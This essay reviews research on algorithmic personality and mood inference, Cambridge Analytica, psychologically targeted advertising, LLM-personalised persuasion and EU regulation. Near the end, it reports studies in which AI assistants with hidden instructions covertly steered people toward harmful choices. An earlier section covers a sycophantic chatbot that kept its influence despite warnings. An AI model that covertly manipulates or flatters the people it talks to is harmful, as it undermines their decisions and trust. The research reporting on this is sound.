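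The experiment was a small pilot with no working meter for comparison, and four of the participants were the researchers' own contacts, who tried successive versions of the system. Springer and colleagues also describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred Big Five traits from people's social media posts. Users were reluctant to correct profiles they disagreed with, and one said, "that's who the system says I am." KnowMe is closer to Stark's concern than a mood meter is, because it describes the whole person.

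People seem less gullible in a second study of the E-meter, which used a working version that was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested it on 41 people recruited online. Among those who saw only an overall reading, the further the reading was from their own rating of what they had written, the less accurate they judged the meter to be (r = −0.90). They apparently trusted their own ratings and judged the meter by them. But they rated their writing after watching the meter, so anyone it had swayed would also have given a rating close to the meter's and judged it accurate.

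Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. This resembles Maya adjusting her posts, but the researchers had asked about deliberate experimentation, and many of the 17 may just have been curious about how the meter worked.

In a small later study, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users trusted themselves when they were sure how they felt, although readings that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. The review in *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) adds that how strongly algorithmic feedback affects people's view of themselves depends on whether they attribute it to their own personality or to something external, such as a software update.

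A change in self-image may also be a correction. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), researchers showed people personality profiles that an AI system had inferred from records of their behaviour at work. In 99 of 411 ratings (24%), participants settled on a score between their own and the system's. After seeing the evidence, one realised that they had been "underestimating how much I speak". Another accepted that they used charm but rejected the word "flirting". People who correct a mistaken view of themselves have learned something, and Stark gives no clear way to distinguish this from conformity.

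The same doubt applies to *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot that used data from a wearable ring. One participant wrote that the ring had shown stress can be "somewhat invisible for me as well". The ring may have detected real stress, or it may have taught the participant to describe an ordinary day as stressful. An interviewee in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025) raised the second possibility as a hypothetical worry, that patients might see an algorithm's conclusion, decide "I'm depressed" and make it part of their identity.

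*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives some indirect support to MacKenzie's point that models can affect sceptics. In the study, 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with an AI system. Warning people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to repair the conflict. The parallel is only partial, because the chatbot was flattering people and not measuring them, but the result suggests that distrust of a system is weak protection against its influence.

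### Emotion recognition and the conjectural sciences

Stark returned to these questions with the computer scientist Jesse Hoey in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (2019), which considers systems that infer emotion from words, emoji and bodily signals such as facial movement, gait and voice. They argue that such models "claim a descriptive power that is also a prescriptive power", because people have to adjust to a supposedly objective measure that is in fact partial. This extends the central claim of the 2018 article from social media to hiring, border security and customer service.

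They do not object to every computer model of emotion. They describe one that combines a sociological theory of emotion with probability theory, and they base some of their recommendations on assistive technology for people with dementia. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a fuller 2021 version of the paper, reports that they want more discussion of emotion recognition in debates about AI ethics.

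Stark's 2023 article is more critical. It develops an idea he used in 2018, the historian Carlo Ginzburg's "conjectural model", in which an investigator infers a hidden reality from small outward clues. Ginzburg's examples include the art historian Giovanni Morelli, who identified painters by how they drew earlobes and fingernails, and Sigmund Freud, who interpreted slips of the tongue. Ginzburg contrasted them with Galileo, whose experiments anyone could repeat.

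Stark argues that machine learning, which finds patterns in large collections of data, often amounts to "automated conjecture" when developers apply it to people. Morelli and Freud had to judge each case separately, but an automated system applies the same kind of inference to everyone. In one of his examples, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, a co-author of the research on Likes, tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Stark compares their study to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from appearance. He concludes that developers should not build certain kinds of system at all, because regulation cannot fix a faulty inference.

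Stark goes too far when he writes that individual human actions can't be reliably aggregated into general, repeatable rules. The modest but recurring correlations between online behaviour and personality scores show some regularity across groups. His objection is much stronger against decisions about one person, because such correlations leave a lot of room for error in individual cases. The two articles are also more consistent than they may seem. The 2018 article argues that a bad model can change people, which strengthens the 2023 article's case for prohibiting bad models.

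### How other scholars have used the idea

Published criticism of the scalable subject seems scarce. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* cites the 2018 article only in passing, on who will be subjected to emotion detection and why, but makes an argument that could amend Stark's account. Much of Campolo's history concerns the psychologist Paul Ekman, who asked people to match photographs of faces with one of six emotions. Ekman's labelled photographs suited machine learning, which needed labelled examples, and in 1992 he joined computer scientists in planning automated systems.

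Campolo argues that this partnership both automated the psychology and changed it. Researchers came to think of emotions as hidden signals that a machine could extract from the noise of the body, perhaps better than a person could. Stark focuses mainly on how psychological models shape users. On Campolo's account, the models change when engineers adopt them, so the norm that users encounter may differ from anything the psychologists proposed.

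Baumer, Taylor and colleagues develop a related concept in *Algorithmic Subjectivities*. Their case studies are a computer analysis of blogs by parents of autistic children and the algorithmic moderation of social media. They describe subjectivities as emerging from a tangle of processes and people, so they put less emphasis on a single platform setting a norm that users must conform to.

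## Can people measured in this way be manipulated?

Stark includes manipulation in his definition of algorithmic psychometrics. His definition combines three claims: that platforms can infer people's traits, that messages tailored to those traits change what people think or do, and that such influence is manipulation rather than ordinary persuasion. Platforms can infer traits, though not very accurately. Experiments can test whether tailoring works, but whether it counts as manipulation also depends on how the word is defined. Commentators often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three, as many did with Cambridge Analytica.

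### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was an offshoot of SCL, a British company that ran influence campaigns for political clients. In 2014 a representative of SCL asked Michal Kosinski for access to the methods behind his study of Facebook Likes. The firm instead worked with Aleksandr Kogan, another researcher at Cambridge University, who built a quiz app called This Is Your Digital Life, similar to the one used in Kosinski's study.

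About 270,000 people installed the app, on the understanding that their answers were for academic use. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, including their Likes, birthdays and home cities. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data from up to 87 million profiles. Kogan's company used the quiz answers to estimate the personalities of people who had never taken the quiz, and passed the results to Cambridge Analytica.

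The firm worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign, which paid it $5.8 million, and then for Donald Trump's. After Trump won, it boasted that its psychographic profiles had been a major factor. Two Swiss journalists argued the same at length and quoted Kosinski as saying, "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists." The firm later denied using psychographics for Trump at all. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told newspapers how the firm had obtained the Facebook data, and in May the firm filed for bankruptcy.

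The official inquiries found clearer evidence of misused data than of changed votes. Facebook's penalties did not depend on whether the ads had influenced voters. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating users' privacy, and Facebook agreed to pay £500,000 to the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law.

In October 2020 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, closed her investigation with a letter to Parliament. She found that Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the Brexit referendum "beyond some initial enquiries". She described its methods as mostly well-known techniques and thought it had probably exaggerated how much data it held on American voters. Some of its staff had doubted its public claims.

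Stark finished his article before most of this was known, and his judgement of the firm has held up fairly well. He leaves open whether its targeting worked, and thinks the Trump campaign's close work with Facebook's staff was arguably far more decisive. He sees a greater danger in platforms' everyday profiling. His abstract does list the Brexit referendum among the firm's projects, as many people did then. He is also less cautious near the end, where he suggests Trump's "data-driven victory" shows that algorithmic psychometrics "may have world-historical consequences". The victory is weak evidence for this if nobody knows whether the targeting worked.

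### The Facebook field experiments

The best-known evidence that such targeting works is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of people high or low in a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" suggested introversion and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion.

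In the first experiment, extraverted and introverted women saw ads for a British beauty retailer. Some ads were written for extraverts and others for introverts, and each group saw both kinds. The second experiment used the same design for a crossword app, with ads written for people high or low in openness. The third tested ads for a puzzle game on fans of similar games, who tended to be introverted. It compared the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action", with a gentler one about winding down after a hard day.

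| Product | People reached | Outcome | Tailored ad (per 100,000 people) | Mismatched or standard ad (per 100,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Installs | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Installs | 374 | 324 |

Matching increased the beauty retailer's sales by about half, but this was only five extra purchases for every 100,000 women, and it made no difference to clicks. With the crossword app, the gain in installs came mainly from people low in openness. Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like. However, they also picked the Likes with the most extreme scores, which should have made the targeting more accurate.

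Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not shown the ads to people at random. Its software looks for the members of an audience who are most likely to respond to each ad. If one beauty ad appeals more to younger women, the software may show it to more of them, and any difference in sales may be due to age rather than personality. In the crossword experiment, the number of people reached ranged from 8,926 to 29,277 across the four combinations of ad and audience, although differences in ad spending could also explain this.

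In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that these algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought the algorithms were unlikely to explain the results. Their view has some support, because each kind of beauty ad sold more to the audience it was written for, whereas an ad that had merely reached keener shoppers should have sold more to both audiences. But the software could have selected different people for each combination of ad and audience, so this pattern does not rule out the algorithms as the explanation. Many of the A/B tests that platforms offer to advertisers have the same weakness.

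Perla, Maran and colleagues were much more sceptical in a later review, *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (2025). They pooled 41 studies and found that digital records predict only about 5% of the variation in personality (a correlation of about 0.22). Tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, they concluded that the whole process, from inferring traits to changing behaviour, had an effect close to zero.

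Errors at each stage help to explain this. Suppose messages matched to a person's true trait have an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.20, the average in a large review of message tailoring. If an advertiser has only a guess that correlates with the trait at 0.22, the effect falls to roughly 0.22 × 0.20, or 0.04.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the beauty experiment, the correlation between seeing a matched ad and buying something was only about 0.002, because very few people bought anything. An effect that psychologists would consider negligible can therefore still earn money for a retailer, but it falls far short of controlling any individual.

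### Political attitudes and votes

Political campaigns can learn less from purchases, so researchers have tested political ads separately. In 2022 Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues ran an experiment, described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 Americans video ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and measured their support for the policy. They used machine learning on the results to work out which ad suited which kind of person, then tested those choices on another 5,000 people.

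For one of the two policies, choosing ads by a single attribute, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad overall. Using up to four attributes brought no further gain. The benefit was smaller for the other policy. Rand concluded that targeting was often worthwhile but "clearly not mind control". The study used attributes such as age, ideology and moral values, and did not test the Big Five. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a more detailed profile necessarily gives a campaign more power.

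Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) did test personality in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They recruited people with high or low openness scores and showed them real political ads from Facebook, ten that matched their openness and five that did not. A pop-up on half of the matched ads warned that the ad seemed tailored to the viewer. In three studies of 432 to 669 people each, participants rated matched ads 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive on a five-point scale. The warnings reduced this difference by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

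Carrella and colleagues treated any difference below about 0.13 points as negligible. By that standard, the warnings made no useful difference, but the advantage of matching was only slightly above the threshold. Participants rated how persuasive the ads seemed, which doesn't show whether the ads changed their minds. Carrella and colleagues cite research in which such ratings predicted later effects, but acknowledge that other psychologists dispute the link.

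Evidence about actual votes is scarcer. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026), Kim, Dahlke and colleagues used software that recorded the Facebook ads shown to a large sample of Americans before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see who had voted. After they weighted the groups to match on 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.9% among people who had seen ads meant to discourage voting and 67.8% among those who had not.

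This study was not a randomised experiment, and its result depends on the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen none. They also convert the difference into 4.7 million lost votes, which seems to assume that every American adult saw such an ad.

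The ads went disproportionately to non-white voters in particular places, and the estimated effects there were much larger, though less precise. Russia's Internet Research Agency, one of the advertisers, found Black voters through ordinary Facebook interest categories such as "Malcolm X". It did not need a personality test to do this, which supports Stark's view that routine profiling matters more than Cambridge Analytica's special methods.

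### Personalised messages from language models

Language models have removed one practical obstacle to psychological targeting, the work of writing a different message for each type of person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than generic ones in seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's political and demographic details were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message.

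Both results may be right, because tailoring works only if different people respond differently to the same message. If everyone finds the same argument convincing, a good writer can persuade them without profiling them. Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers dispute whether people's responses differ in this way.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) show how tailoring can go wrong in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. GPT-4's smartwatch ad for people high in openness described the watch as an extension of their creativity, while its ad for people low in openness mentioned payments and health data. Participants generally preferred the second, more practical ad, whatever their personality. In this first study, matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic. It worked more reliably once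 the researchers told the model to keep the product's main features in every version. The outcomes were again people's own ratings.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations, a more demanding test. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on inferred traits, because people the model mislabels would receive the wrong appeal, and their lost donations could cancel the gain from everyone else.

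Personalisation may also matter less than how persuasive a model is in general. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a study of political conversations with chatbots in which personalisation had a small effect compared with the model's size, training and rhetorical strategy. Models newer than GPT-4 may be better at tailoring messages, but they may also write better messages for everyone.

### Targeting by mood

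A person's mood changes from hour to hour, so a platform that could detect it might choose when to show an ad as well as what the ad contains. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document from Facebook's Australian office. According to Stark, the document suggested that the company had offered to let advertisers target teenagers by mood in real time, including when they felt stressed, worthless or like a failure.

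Facebook replied that it had no tool for targeting people by their emotional state. It described the document as research on anonymous, aggregated data, which it had never used to target ads. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at the company, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook could tell when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. She also said that advertisers saw a girl deleting a selfie as a good time to sell her beauty products. Meta, as the company is now called, rejected her testimony as false.

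The document and the testimony are evidence of what Facebook could do and what it offered advertisers. Neither shows that the ads increased sales, or how accurately the company detected moods.

An experiment in Australia gives some idea of how live emotional data might affect persuasion. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. While the participants did not yet know this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations with data and 26% of those without.

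Ratings of persuasiveness were lower after the researchers revealed the sensing, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot changed fewer opinions, which is a good reason not to treat ratings and opinion change as equivalent measures. However, the sample was very small. The chatbot also received the heart-rate data together with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it had neither in the other conversations. The instructions alone might therefore have made it more persuasive, even if the data were useless.

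### Persuasion and manipulation

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as open guidance through arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden aim, often by exploiting people's biases or emotional weaknesses.

They tested manipulation in this sense on 233 people, who discussed imaginary decisions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with a manipulative assistant and 13% with a neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not increase the harm. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. The results suggest that an assistant with a hidden aim can do harm without sophisticated psychological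 tactics, though people might be more careful when their own money and relationships are at stake.

By this definition, many personality-matched ads are borderline cases. A woman who sees an ad for make-up knows that somebody wants to sell her make-up, but not that her Likes determined the ad's wording. If the ad is truthful and merely suits her taste, there is little reason to call it manipulation. A casino that looked for people whose traits are associated with problem gambling, a danger that Matz and colleagues raise themselves, would be manipulative because it would exploit a weakness. Carrella and colleagues add that a political party could make contradictory promises to different voters, since neither group would see what the other had been told. This would also be manipulative, because the party would be hiding a deception.

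Lee Vinsel, a scholar in Stark's field of STS, has criticised writers who accept a technology company's exaggerated claims and present the promised benefits as dangers. He calls this "criti-hype". Cambridge Analytica attracted a lot of it, which can be good publicity for a company that sells influence. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* repeats a newspaper's report that the firm had psychological profiles of 230 million Americans, under a heading that calls psychology a "destroyer of democracies". In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) state that the firm was involved in the Vote Leave campaign, more than three years after the Information Commissioner found no such involvement.

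Stark mostly avoids this mistake by reporting that others dismissed the firm's claims as hype, but he still writes about manipulation without giving much evidence that it works.

In Stark's defence, covert profiling can wrong people even when it fails. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if the diary is dull. Most of the people in Kogan's data had never installed his app, so they had no chance to refuse. Carrella and colleagues also object that platforms hold a great deal of information about people who do not know what that information is. This is a good argument against the profiling, but it establishes a violation of privacy, or at most an attempt at manipulation, and not that anyone's vote or purchase changed.

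### Legal limits in the European Union

European law now restricts profiling without requiring proof that it works. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know to be minors, which would cover the practice alleged in Australia. It also bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. The AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover most personality-matched ads.

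A separate regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Online campaigns may use personal data to target political ads only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Kogan's data on users' friends would meet neither condition. Personality is not itself on the list of sensitive data, so a campaign could still use a personality test with the voter's consent.

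Germany held its federal election in February 2025, before these rules applied, so its parties could still buy targeted ads on Facebook and Instagram under the older laws. Meta and Google have since stopped selling political ads in the EU, and both blamed the regulation. Parties can still publish ordinary posts on Facebook and Instagram, where algorithms still use personal data to decide who sees them.
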